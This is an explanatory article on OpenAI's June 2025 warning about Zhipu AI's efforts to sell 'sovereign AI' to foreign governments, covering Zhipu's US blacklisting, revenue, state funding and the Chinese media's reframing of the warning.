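# OpenAI's June 2025 warning about Zhipu AI's deals with foreign governments

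## Zhipu, its US blacklisting and the market for government AI

On 25 June 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, published a newsletter item about a Chinese rival, Zhipu AI. *Chinese Progress at the Front* said that Zhipu was making headway in getting other governments to adopt Chinese AI, and Reuters (2025) reported the warning the same day. The United States had blacklisted Zhipu five months earlier. OpenAI had its own programme for foreign governments, OpenAI for Countries, which it had launched seven weeks before the warning.

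### The company

Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, who both taught computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded Zhipu in 2019. Caixin Global (2025) describes the company as a start-up incubated at the university. Zhipu's main product is the GLM series of large language models, AI systems like those behind ChatGPT that learn from very large amounts of text to process and produce language. GLM stands for General Language Model, a name that comes from a training method in which the researchers blanked out stretches of text and had the model fill them in.

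Investors count Zhipu among China's "AI tigers", half a dozen or so young companies that develop their own large models and have raised money at high valuations. Tencent and Alibaba, two of the country's biggest internet companies, have invested in it, as have several state-backed funds. TechCentral put its 2024 valuation at close to $3 billion. Caixin Global reported that Zhipu had revenue of $27.3 million in the first half of 2025 and lost $329 million.

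The company that OpenAI called Zhipu has used several names. In January 2025 the US government listed it as Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, with Zhipu AI and Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology as aliases. In July 2025 it adopted the brand Z.ai outside China. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 as Knowledge Atlas, the name in HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices*. In July 2026 the company changed its registered English name again, to Z.AI Co., Ltd. The Chinese name on its filings stayed the same across the last two changes.

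Zhipu made most of its money in 2025 from on-premise deployment, installing models on customers' own machines instead of serving them from the cloud. Most of those customers were institutions in mainland China. On-premise work brought in about 85% of revenue in the first half of the year and 73.7% over the full year, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*.

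The on-premise share of Zhipu's revenue has since fallen to 13.5%, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. The other 86.5% came from its online platform, where developers and businesses pay for each use of a model. On-premise revenue also fell in absolute terms, by about a fifth in a year, from roughly RMB162 million to RMB129 million, while total revenue grew fivefold. The description of Zhipu as a company that installs models for institutions was accurate in 2025, when OpenAI issued its warning, but it fits poorly in late 2026.

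### The Entity List rule of January 2025

The blacklist is the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may receive goods and technology covered by US export rules only under a licence. A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and where appropriate the Treasury, decides who goes on it. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one. To list an organisation, it must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organisation has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them.

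The rule blacklisting Zhipu appeared in the Federal Register (2025) on 16 January 2025, four days before the Biden administration left office. It added eleven Chinese companies to the list, and ten of them were Zhipu and its subsidiaries. Six of the ten have addresses in Beijing, including four in the same building on Zhongguancun East Road, and the rest are in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The committee explained all ten listings in one sentence, saying the companies advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research".

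The committee published no evidence for that sentence. It named no military customer, contract or product, and did not distinguish between the parent company and subsidiaries such as the one in Nanjing. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had issued a press release the day before, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), which gives the same reason and adds no facts. The committee gave slightly more detail about the eleventh company, Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics, which it said was co-developing lithography technology, used to print circuits on chips, for advanced chip plants in China. Export-control rules of this kind take effect without a public comment period, so nobody outside the government had a formal chance to question the reason beforehand.

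Zhipu protested that the decision lacked a factual basis. An outsider can't settle that from the rule. The legal test implies that the committee had some supporting material, and the listing is decent evidence that a majority of its members found it persuasive. The listing is much weaker evidence of what Zhipu has done for the Chinese military, because the grounds for the committee's judgement remain unpublished.

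The blacklisting requires Zhipu's suppliers to get a licence for every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations. These items include American goods, software and technology anywhere in the world, along with some foreign products that contain American parts or derive from American technology. The requirement applies to exports from the United States, re-exports from a third country and transfers within one country, whenever a listed company is a party to the transaction. Officials review applications under a presumption of denial, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology policy, says approval for Zhipu is "highly unlikely". Zhipu lost less than these rules suggest because, as TechCentral noted, earlier export controls had already restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips from Nvidia and other American makers.

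The listing restricts what Zhipu can receive. It does not forbid Zhipu to sell abroad or foreign governments to buy. A Malaysian ministry does not breach the Entity List by signing a contract for Zhipu to install a model on the ministry's own servers. A problem would arise if the job required American technology to pass to Zhipu. For example, a Malaysian company that wanted to hand over US-made servers to Zhipu would need a licence from Washington and would probably not get one. The listing may also deter governments that care about their standing in Washington, though that pressure is political and has no basis in the rule.

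Zhipu's entries in the January rule cite only the general provision, section 744.11 of the regulations, and carry no footnote, although at least one published account places the company under the stricter "Footnote 4" designation. Footnote 4 extends the licence requirement to more products made outside the United States with American technology or software, which makes it harder for a company to get around the controls by buying from, say, a Taiwanese chip plant. The Bureau of Industry and Security states explicitly when it imposes the designation. It did so in March 2025 for the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another Chinese developer of large models, and again in a September 2025 rule in the Federal Register that named the companies receiving it.

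Diplomacy also affects which companies are put on the list. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, Zhipu's better-known Chinese competitor, but that the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The fact that Zhipu was listed in 2025 and DeepSeek was not is therefore weak evidence of how the two companies differ.

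The US government has since added other kinds of measures, which do not follow from the 2025 listing. In October 2026 it ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies, and Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported both the order and Beijing's objection. This order does restrict buying, but only by US agencies. The following month, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributed delays in releasing Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, partly to new American limits on access to data centres outside China.

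### What governments buy as sovereign AI

Zhipu and OpenAI were both courting governments that wanted "sovereign AI". Strictly, the term means AI models, data and computing that a country controls itself, but sellers often use it for almost any arrangement that places some of the equipment in the customer's country.

The attractions are fairly practical. A health ministry may not want patient records to leave the country, and a model built mainly for English speakers may serve its citizens poorly. Governments also hope that local data centres will bring local industry. They fear being cut off by their suppliers too, and a Washington committee's vote to close off Zhipu's access to American technology gave them some reason for that fear.

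Very few countries can afford to build an entire AI system themselves. Schwartz (2025), in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*, reported on a May 2025 panel in Malaysia where two AI executives discussed the alternatives. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, proposed a division of labour: "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering." Kiril Evtimov, chief technology officer of the Emirati AI company G42, suggested that countries use open-source models for particular purposes, such as government services, where other costs grow too high. Both men had something to sell, but Evtimov conceded more than a seller normally would when he said, "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get."

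A government in this market usually buys a model together with computing hardware, or a share in a data centre, to run it on. The supplier's engineers then adapt the model to the national language and the government's own documents, connect it to existing software and train the staff who will maintain it. How much control the government has depends on who holds the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In an on-premise deployment, the government has a copy of the parameters on its own machines, so officials can query the model without sending anything to the supplier. They may still need the supplier for repairs and new versions.

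An open-weight model loosens that tie further, because anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's continuing help. Zhipu has released many of its models this way. But a ministry that has built its software, data formats and staff training around one family of models will still find it expensive to switch to another. Economists call this lock-in, and it can arise as readily with an American supplier as with a Chinese one.

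In its results for 2025, Zhipu (Knowledge Atlas Technology) told shareholders that it had gone beyond exporting software and was now supplying "national-level large model infrastructure" abroad through a "sovereign AI" model.

### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI (2025) launched its competing programme on 7 May 2025 as part of Stargate, the data-centre project it had announced that January with President Trump, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI offered to help partner countries build data centres at home, provide their citizens with a customised ChatGPT and raise a national start-up fund from local money and its own. In return, the partners would invest in expanding Stargate and so, in OpenAI's words, in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI initially aimed for ten projects and promised to coordinate with the US government.

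The United Arab Emirates came first. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, and the company expected the first 200 megawatts to start up in 2026. The Emirates also agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites and were to become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. According to the joint press release, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE*, G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it.

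That arrangement gives the host country less control than the word "sovereign" might suggest. In a statement on the programme's security, OpenAI reserved the right to approve every person or organisation with access to its models, and warned that some advanced models might carry risks incompatible with certain deployment environments. Both conditions have good security reasons, since a stolen model is very hard to get back, but they also mean that the Emirates host the machines while an American company decides who has access to the model. An on-premise installation of an open-weight Zhipu model would give a government more control over access, whatever else might worry it about the supplier. The same statement lists a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" among the programme's three guiding principles, and OpenAI added that it was in contact with the officials who oversee export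 controls.

China already had a channel for selling technology to foreign governments in the Belt and Road Initiative, the programme of infrastructure investment and partnerships abroad that it began in 2013. The Digital Silk Road covers the programme's work in telecommunications, data and other digital technology. OpenAI described Zhipu's foreign offers as an extension of both. It listed the United Arab Emirates among the countries where Zhipu was making these offers, a month after announcing its own first partnership there.

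## What OpenAI claimed and what the deals amounted to

OpenAI published its warning in The Prompt, a newsletter it writes for readers in Washington. The item is a few hundred words long and almost entirely about Zhipu. OpenAI argued that new models get most of the attention, but that the Chinese Communist Party's progress with foreign governments is "just as significant".

### The claims in the newsletter

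OpenAI named seven countries where Zhipu was offering its products to governments and state-owned companies: Vietnam, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. Zhipu would supply either a national language model with the infrastructure to run it, or a ready-made "AI-in-a-box" that it sold with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and Ascend AI chips. It would also advise governments on how to regulate and supervise the technology.

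OpenAI said Zhipu was forming an alliance to build national models with governments in Southeast Asia and along the Belt and Road, opening joint innovation centres, and setting up safety labs such as a "Dubai Content-Safety Lab". OpenAI said Chinese sources, which it did not name, corroborated the Dubai lab.

It also said that Zhipu was underwriting projects with Huawei hardware and Gulf money, though not on the scale of Stargate. Its example of Gulf money was an investment by Prosperity7, a fund belonging to the Saudi oil company Aramco, in a $400 million funding round for Zhipu. That is weak support for the claim, because investors in a funding round buy a stake in the company, and Zhipu may spend the money on anything, including research in Beijing.

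OpenAI said the aim was "to lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets" before American or European rivals could do the same. It cited no Zhipu document or executive to support this. The only executive it quoted, chairman Liu Debing, hoped to "contribute China's AI power to the world", a statement one would expect from any ambitious exporter.

OpenAI said its analysts had a list of "concrete" initiatives involving Indonesia, Vietnam, Malaysia, Kenya, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and "an unidentified Belt and Road country". The list did not include Singapore, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, although OpenAI had named all three as places where Zhipu was offering infrastructure and had said the safety lab was in Dubai. OpenAI did not publish the analysts' work or give a contract, customer or price for any foreign project.

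Zhipu had itself publicised some of what OpenAI described. DealStreetAsia's *Ahead of IPO, Zhipu AI partners Alibaba Cloud for overseas expansion* covered a speech that Carol Lin, a Zhipu vice-president, gave at a technology conference in April 2025. Lin said the company was pitching localised sovereign AI agents to governments around the world. By then Zhipu had offices in the Middle East, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Kingdom, and was running joint innovation centres in Indonesia and Vietnam, among other places. Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post's *China's Zhipu eyes expansion via Belt and Road Initiative* that the company planned to use the initiative to expand abroad. OpenAI's claim that Zhipu was courting foreign governments was therefore well supported, but there was much less evidence for its claims about how far Zhipu had got and to what end.

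### From "offering" to "securing contracts"

OpenAI wrote of Zhipu's "notable progress" and said the company was "offering" infrastructure. It mentioned contracts only in a later passage, which listed "numerous government procurement contracts", next to a figure for state-backed investment, as evidence of Zhipu's links with the Chinese state. Those are most naturally read as contracts with Chinese authorities. Reuters reported that OpenAI had seen Zhipu make notable progress "in securing government contracts across several regions", which OpenAI had not written. Reuters probably combined the two passages.

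Reuters also wrote that Zhipu "provides" its products to governments and state-owned enterprises in five countries. Its list left out Vietnam and Indonesia, where OpenAI's analysts had listed concrete initiatives, but kept Singapore and Saudi Arabia, where they had listed none. Quartz's *OpenAI says a Chinese startup is gaining ground* likewise recast the progress as progress "in securing contracts". Gao and Li's headline, *OpenAI flags Zhipu AI as China's Digital Silk Road enforcer*, used the word "enforcer", which OpenAI never used.

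Axios, which had the story as an exclusive, gave the most faithful version. *OpenAI flags China's global ambitions* (2025) described Zhipu as "aggressively courting" governments and "trying to make inroads". The wording affects how advanced the business looks, because a ministry that hears a pitch has not committed to pay for anything. Citing the Reuters report as proof that Zhipu had won government contracts in Kenya or Saudi Arabia relies on a claim that OpenAI did not make.

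### The projects, country by country

Malaysia is the clearest case of a project that went into operation. Pandaily's *Zhipu Advances Malaysia’s Sovereign AI Initiative* (2026) reported Zhipu's announcement that a national AI platform and the Z·UM AI Lab, which trains Malaysian specialists, had gone live there. The platform gives users in Malaysia online access to AI models and runs on Zhipu's open-weight models, adapted to the country's languages. The news came out on 1 January 2026, a week before Zhipu's shares began trading, when the company had good reason to show progress abroad. Still, a working national platform goes beyond a sales pitch, and it supports OpenAI's warning better than anything OpenAI published.

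According to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia launches sovereign AI stack with DeepSeek and Huawei GPUs*, Malaysia's Communications Ministry launched a system much like the "AI-in-a-box" OpenAI described, but with DeepSeek's model instead of Zhipu's. A Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, ran the service on a server with eight Huawei Ascend chips. Skyvast and a Chinese partner, Leadyo, planned to deploy 3,000 advanced chips in all.

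In Indonesia and Vietnam, the innovation centres were the only Zhipu activity on the public record at the time of the warning. "Innovation centre" can mean a large engineering team or a demonstration room, and OpenAI gave no budget, staff numbers or local partner for either country. In Singapore, Zhipu had an office and some paying customers. OpenAI's only specific evidence for Saudi Arabia was the Aramco fund's investment in Zhipu. OpenAI did not describe the Kenyan initiative.

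The alliance sounds like the grandest of these projects. CGTN (2026), the English-language arm of China's state broadcaster, called it the "International Alliance for Independent Large Model Co-construction" and said that Zhipu leads it with ten ASEAN countries and ten Belt and Road countries as partners. ASEAN had only ten members until Timor-Leste joined in October 2025, so the alliance, taken literally, would include the Philippines, a US treaty ally. But CGTN named no ministry that had signed anything, and a country might count as a partner if just one company or university there took part. The number of countries is therefore poor evidence of how many governments have adopted Zhipu's models.

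### Zhipu's overseas revenue

Zhipu's accounts for the first half of 2025 close five days after OpenAI's warning, so they give a good measure of its foreign business at the time. Total revenue was RMB190.9 million, of which RMB17.9 million (about $2.5 million) came from customers in Southeast Asia, all from on-premise deployment. Zhipu spent nearly ninety times that Southeast Asian revenue on research and development in the same six months.

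CGTN gave Southeast Asia's share of total revenue as 11.1%, and the share of all overseas customers as 11.6%. Both percentages use the wrong total:

- 17.9 ÷ 190.9 = 9.4% of all revenue
- 17.9 ÷ 161.8 = 11.1% of on-premise revenue

CGTN's own comparison points to the slip, since it set the 2025 figures against a share of "localized deployment revenue" in 2024.

Zhipu sells to both private companies and public bodies and does not separate the two in its overseas figures. The RMB17.9 million is therefore the most it could have earned from installing models for governments in the region, and the true amount may be much lower. The only countries Zhipu names under the heading are Malaysia and Singapore.

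Zhipu's on-premise revenue was even smaller in the other countries on OpenAI's list. Outside Southeast Asia and China, it totaled RMB0.86 million, about $120,000, for the half-year. That total includes some revenue from the United States, along with any from Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Kenya.

Some real business could be missing from the accounts, for two reasons. Zhipu books on-premise revenue only once the customer has accepted delivery, so a contract signed in spring 2025 for later installation would not appear. It also gave no regional breakdown of its RMB29.1 million in cloud revenue, but even if all of it had come from abroad, the overseas share of total revenue would have been only about a quarter.

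OpenAI's phrase "notable progress" is more accurate as a description of growth. Zhipu had no overseas on-premise revenue before 2024. It earned about RMB1.5 million from that business in 2024, including Hong Kong, and RMB18.8 million in the first half of 2025. Even after that growth, all of Southeast Asia brought in less than Zhipu's largest single customer, who paid about RMB21 million.

Less information is available about the deals after June 2025. Zhipu, reporting as Knowledge Atlas Technology, had revenue of RMB724.3 million for 2025. It gave no regional figures, explaining that its revenue was "substantially derived from customers located in the PRC". In the same document, it told shareholders about its exports of national AI infrastructure. Both statements can be true if the national projects bring in little money.

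The revenue note in Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* has no geographic breakdown either. Zhipu wrote that it had "proactively scaled back" its on-premise business, which licenses models to run on customers' own machines and is the kind of sale that most resembles the "AI-in-a-box". On-premise revenue fell to about $19 million, including China. That total sets another ceiling on what foreign governments could have paid for such systems, but it excludes payments for models used as an online service.

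### How far a government would be locked in

OpenAI's best argument is about lock-in, which can start with one inexpensive purchase and so does not depend on how much revenue the deals produce. When a ministry that has bought a Chinese system wants to expand it, the cheapest option is more equipment of the same kind. Each decision is sensible on its own, but after several, changing suppliers is a large project that nobody wants to pay for.

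If that happens, a few million dollars of early sales could matter a great deal, and the US government would be too late if it waited for alarming revenue before responding. Adoption may then matter as much as quality, because a better American model would not displace an installed Chinese one unless the improvement was worth more than the cost of switching. The spread of Chinese models gives some support to this concern. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls Chinese-made open-weight models "unavoidable" in the global competition.

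The argument is strongest for hardware. Zhipu's engineers reported that the Chinese chips they used to serve one of their models, GLM-5.3-Flash, were short of memory capacity and bandwidth. They built a dedicated engine to work around this, and the finished system performed three times as well as their first attempt on the same machines. A customer who switches to different chips loses the benefit of such tuning and has to pay someone to redo it. That cost may be falling, though. Zhipu reported that an AI agent helped its engineers write the low-level routines and halved the development time, and a customer trying to leave could use such an agent too.

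The case for lock-in is much weaker for the model itself, because other companies can host Zhipu's open-weight models. Google Cloud's *GLM 5* lists Zhipu's February 2026 model as a service with processing in the United States. Malaysian Business' *Huawei Cloud MaaS grand launch across Asia Pacific* reported that Huawei's cloud business supports the same model in an Asia-Pacific service it announced in Jakarta in April 2026. A government that fell out with Zhipu could keep using the model through another host or on its own machines, but it would still need Zhipu for new versions.

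Zhang and Chen (2026), both at Fudan University in Shanghai, make the positive case for this arrangement. In *“主权人工智能”在“全球南方”的兴起及中国的合作应对* ("The rise of 'sovereign AI' in the Global South and China's cooperative response"), they argue from the examples of Brazil and Indonesia that sovereign AI helps developing countries gain technological autonomy. They say China supports this by combining open-source models with local deployment. Because they work in China and their article advocates Chinese cooperation, it is better evidence of how China presents the offer than of how Indonesia has fared.

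The DeepSeek system in Malaysia runs on Huawei chips without a Zhipu model, so buying Huawei hardware does not in itself tie a country to Zhipu. This weakens the idea that Zhipu is the company locking countries in. It weakens OpenAI's broader concern less, because a ministry that replaces Zhipu's model with DeepSeek's on the same machines is still using Chinese hardware and a Chinese model.

OpenAI's claim about standards has the least support. OpenAI did not name any standard that any of the seven countries had adopted. A country that wrote its safety tests or procurement rules around Chinese practice might keep them long after it had replaced the model, and the lab in Dubai could conceivably lead to such tests or rules.

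### Coding subscriptions and GLM-5.2

Zhipu's fastest growth since the warning has come from selling directly to programmers. By late 2025 its coding assistant, which cost as little as RMB20 (under $3) a month, had 150,000 paying users in 184 countries, according to CGTN. Their subscriptions were worth more than RMB100 million a year at that point. Six months at that rate would be nearly three times what Zhipu earned in Southeast Asia in the first half of 2025, although the subscribers include people in China.

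Low prices were part of Zhipu's plan at first. Liu, the chairman, said in January 2026 that charging one-seventh of what rivals did was an advantage "the world can't ignore". The following month Zhipu raised the price of its coding plan by 30%. By the end of August the average pay-per-use price on its online platform had roughly doubled since the start of the year, and usage had grown more than fortyfold. Cloud revenue for the first half of 2026 was RMB825.2 million, up from RMB29.1 million a year earlier. Low prices were evidently not the only reason customers chose Zhipu. In August 2026 Hong Kong's The Standard still described the company's revenue as a fraction of what US labs report.

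Better models explain much of the growth. GLM-5.2 can process up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once and ranks among the world's leading open-source models, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). The city government is hardly a neutral judge of a Beijing company, but usage of the model's successors also suggests that they are strong. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash in August 2026, and says the Flash version outperforms GLM-5.2 at a tenth of the price.

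Before that release, Zhipu anonymously put GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter and OpenCode, two services that let developers choose among many companies' models, under the name Ox-Alpha. Within a week it was the most heavily used model on both. Such previews are often free, which inflates usage, but the developers who picked it were not responding to a trade delegation or a Belt and Road agreement. On OpenRouter, they can switch to a competitor by simply changing the model's name in a line of code, whereas a ministry that had installed Huawei servers would need a budget and probably several years to switch.

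## How Zhipu and Chinese media answered

Zhipu publicly contested its American blacklisting in January 2025, but it does not seem to have answered OpenAI's June warning. Chinese news outlets reported the warning, and several treated it as praise.

### The January 2025 statement

Zhipu published its statement on 15 January 2025, before the listing appeared in the Federal Register. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* printed the full text in Chinese and English. Zhipu strongly opposed the decision, which it said "lacks factual basis", and promised to keep taking part in global AI. It said the listing would not materially affect its business because it had the core technology for every stage of building a large model.

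Zhipu did not say which fact the US government had got wrong. The Commerce Department had accused it of advancing China's military modernisation, but Zhipu did not mention any work for the military. Its rebuttal was thin, although the department had published no evidence for it to rebut.

Zhipu's forecast about its business looked sound at first, as revenue more than quadrupled in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier. Before its stock market listing, Zhipu told investors that it had not relied on any item covered by the US export rules between 2022 and mid-2025. But it bought computing services from outside providers, and its statement does not show which chips they used. Its directors expected no material harm, but they assumed that Washington would not widen the restrictions.

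### No direct reply to OpenAI

Zhipu did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters when OpenAI published its post on 25 June, according to Lamba (2025), in *OpenAI says China's Zhipu AI gaining ground*. It did not immediately respond to CNBC either, according to the CNBC article reposted in Newsio's *Blacklisted by the U.S. and backed by Beijing, this Chinese AI startup*. The article next reports chairman Liu Debing's hope of contributing China's AI power to the world, which makes the remark look like a reply, but Liu had made it the week before and OpenAI quoted it in its post.

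Neither Zhipu nor China's foreign ministry appears to have made any later public reply in English or Chinese. Beijing's general objections to US blacklists, including its protest at the October 2026 order to civilian agencies, do not address what OpenAI wrote.

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, came closest to replying in an interview with the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, on 28 July 2025. *智谱GLM-4.5,这款国产旗舰大模型开源成全球焦点* ("Zhipu's GLM-4.5: this Chinese flagship model goes open source and draws global attention"), by Liu and Hu, introduced Zhipu as the competitor that OpenAI had named. Zhang said Zhipu was not completely closed like OpenAI and preferred to develop its technology openly. He did not address OpenAI's claims about state money, official contacts or locking in foreign governments.

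### How a warning became an endorsement

The Chinese technology press had begun to recast the post within a week. Fast Technology's *OpenAI's latest Chinese competitor named* (2025) reported on 1 July that OpenAI credited Zhipu with remarkable results overseas and with having exported infrastructure to seven countries. OpenAI had written only that Zhipu was "offering" infrastructure there. The English version is a machine translation, so its exact wording is weak evidence, but the overall tone is admiring. Fast Technology also reported that Chinese internet users were joking about OpenAI's "reverse advertising for Chinese AI".

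A month later, the state news agency Xinhua quoted the post in *China's AI firms roll out DeepSeek rivals in open-source drive* (2025), a story about new Chinese models. It said OpenAI's researchers had noted that Zhipu was "independently building rival models at highly competitive prices". OpenAI had written "independently developing rival models with competitive pricing". Someone probably translated the sentence into Chinese and back, which would explain "building" for "developing". The added "highly", which strengthens the compliment, is harder to explain by translation. Xinhua did not mention the rest of the post. The broadcaster CGTN also ran the altered quotation, in *China's AI firms release DeepSeek rivals in open tech drive*, and credited Xinhua.

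By the end of 2025, OpenAI's attention had become a selling point for Zhipu's shares. In December the financial news service Zhitongcaijing told investors that OpenAI had listed the company as its main global competitor, in *Smart Spectrum Announced, “The World's First Big Model Stock” Is Here!* ("Smart Spectrum" is a literal machine translation of Zhipu's name). OpenAI had not ranked its competitors. When the shares began trading in January, CGTN (2026) called Zhipu a key player in sovereign AI, "a status recognized by OpenAI".

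Some of this recognition was circular. OpenAI had written that Zhipu was offering what "some Chinese media" called China's answer to OpenAI for Countries. Fast Technology then reported that OpenAI's analysts had described Zhipu's product as a Chinese version of OpenAI's, presenting a comparison from the Chinese press as an American judgement. The later coverage is therefore not independent evidence that Zhipu was winning over foreign governments.

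### The case for Zhipu

Zhipu's ownership and its offer to governments could support a better defense of the company than any of these outlets made. Its founders and their associated shareholders, who have agreed to vote together, held about 33% of the shares before the listing. Tencent had invested RMB200 million, the delivery company Meituan RMB300 million, and Prosperity7, the Saudi Aramco fund that OpenAI mentioned, RMB213 million (about $30 million). Much like OpenAI, Zhipu was offering governments a national model, the machines to run it and some advice.

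Zhipu had also become the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Fifteen other companies signed at the same time. These voluntary pledges commit AI developers to assess severe risks from their models and explain how they would handle them. Signing is some evidence that Zhipu wanted foreigners to be able to judge its conduct by shared standards, but it doesn't show whether the company works for the Chinese military.

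Tang Jie, one of Zhipu's founders, wrote in a July 2026 internal memo that the most advanced AI should stay broadly accessible instead of belonging to a select few, according to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026). Tang argued that security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. Applied to governments, this argument implies that a ministry has less to fear from its supplier if it can inspect and run a model itself than if it rents access.

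This argument leaves out a risk of openness. Zhipu said that its open-weight model GLM-5.3 outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Defenders can download the model to look for holes in their own systems, but attackers can also download it to look for holes to exploit. Zhipu can watch for misuse on its own platform, but it can't monitor or recall copies running elsewhere. Tang also has a commercial reason to favour openness, since free models attract developers who may later pay for Zhipu's services.

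### OpenAI's figure of $1.4 billion

OpenAI's most concrete evidence of Zhipu's links with the state was "over $1.4 billion in state-backed investment", which is more than Zhipu had raised from all its investors. Before its listing, the company disclosed eight rounds of financing worth just over RMB8.36 billion (about $1.2 billion), and the individual investments add up to that total. The last round closed in May 2025, a month before OpenAI's post, and the total includes the money from Tencent, Meituan and the Saudi fund.

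State money was nonetheless a large part of it. Five investments from funds and companies tied to local governments come to RMB2 billion, or about 24% of the total:

- RMB500 million from the Zhongguancun Science City fund in Beijing
- RMB500 million from Zhuhai Huafa, a state-owned group in the southern city of Zhuhai
- RMB500 million from a fund in Shanghai's Pudong district
- RMB300 million from the industrial fund of Beijing's Daxing district
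- RMB200 million from Beijing's AI industry fund

The state's real share is higher. The largest investment, RMB950 million from a venture fund in Tianjin, may also include government money, which would raise the share to about 35%. Global Neighbours' *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* also mentions state funds from Hangzhou and Chengdu. With those included, the state's share might approach half, or about $600 million, which is still well under half of what OpenAI reported.

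OpenAI gave no breakdown, so the source of its figure is unclear. OpenAI may have mistaken Zhipu's total funding for the state's share. Dealroom's *Zhipu AI*, a profile in a funding database, puts the total raised from private and state-backed investors by April 2025 at over $1.4 billion. But the profile is partly AI-written and mentions a model that Zhipu released in July 2025, so its text was written after OpenAI's post, and the figure could have come from that post.

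Another possibility is that OpenAI added up announced investments, which can exceed the amounts actually invested. DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* (2025) reported that two Shanghai state investors announced on 2 July 2025 that they were putting RMB1 billion into Zhipu. Zhipu's own list of investments shows only the RMB500 million from Pudong. That announcement came a week after OpenAI's post, but earlier ones may also have overstated what was invested. Government grants are too small to explain the gap. Zhipu's "other income", where a company would normally record them, came to about RMB36 million from 2022 to mid-2025. Loans from state-owned banks could be large enough, but a loan is not an investment in the ordinary sense.

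OpenAI's figure is wrong unless it was counting something other than investment in Zhipu's shares, though Zhipu did have substantial state backing.

### State support and state direction

OpenAI also cited Zhipu's government procurement contracts, its work on national technical standards and its leaders' frequent contact with officials, including Premier Li Qiang. Reuters summarized these links by calling Zhipu "backed by the Chinese Communist Party", a phrase OpenAI had not used.

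The contracts show that the Chinese state is one of Zhipu's customers. One of the company's public-sector systems monitors city bus traffic and estimates arrival times, which has little to do with foreign policy. OpenAI itself won a $200 million contract from the US Defense Department in the same month as its warning. Work on standards gives Zhipu a say in the rules for its own industry, as it would for a company in most countries. The meeting with Premier Li is better evidence of political favour, but without knowing what they discussed, an outsider can't tell whether Li was giving instructions or Zhipu was asking for help.

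Most of the traceable state money came from cities and districts. Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) describes a series of investments by state-owned funds across China. Local investors such as Daxing's district fund probably have no view on which AI model a foreign government such as Kenya's should use. Local governments usually want jobs, tax revenue and a well-known technology company to show off. Beijing's city government, for example, promoted one of Zhipu's models on its website under the headline *'Made-in-Beijing' Large-Scale Model GLM-4.5 Released, Drawing Global Media Attention* (2025).

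The municipal explanation is incomplete, because Chinese cities answer to the same party as the national government and their officials have good reason to favour industries that Beijing has made a priority. A fund connected with the national social security system also invested about RMB200 million. State investors then bought more shares at the listing. CGTN counted "Beijing's core state-owned capital" among the eleven cornerstone investors, which together took 70% of the offering.

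State support can also affect foreign markets without anyone giving an order. Zhipu lost more than twelve times its revenue in the first half of 2025 and could not have kept going without outside funding. Money from city funds helped it develop models and pitch them abroad. An American competitor could fairly complain about that even if no official had ever spoken to Zhipu about Malaysia.

Zhipu's executives openly share some of the state's aims. In the Global Times interview, Zhang Peng called open source a major strategic direction for the country and said that meeting China's needs in AI was part of Zhipu's purpose. Many executives in a strategic industry would say the same, out of conviction or prudence. OpenAI published no specific proof that the state directs Zhipu, such as an official instruction to pursue a particular government, or state finance for a foreign contract on the condition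 that the customer used Zhipu.

### Beijing's talks on limiting foreign access

The clearest sign of what the state could require of Zhipu is a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese authorities had spent about a month discussing limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu attended the discussions. Reuters relied on three unnamed people, according to China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026).

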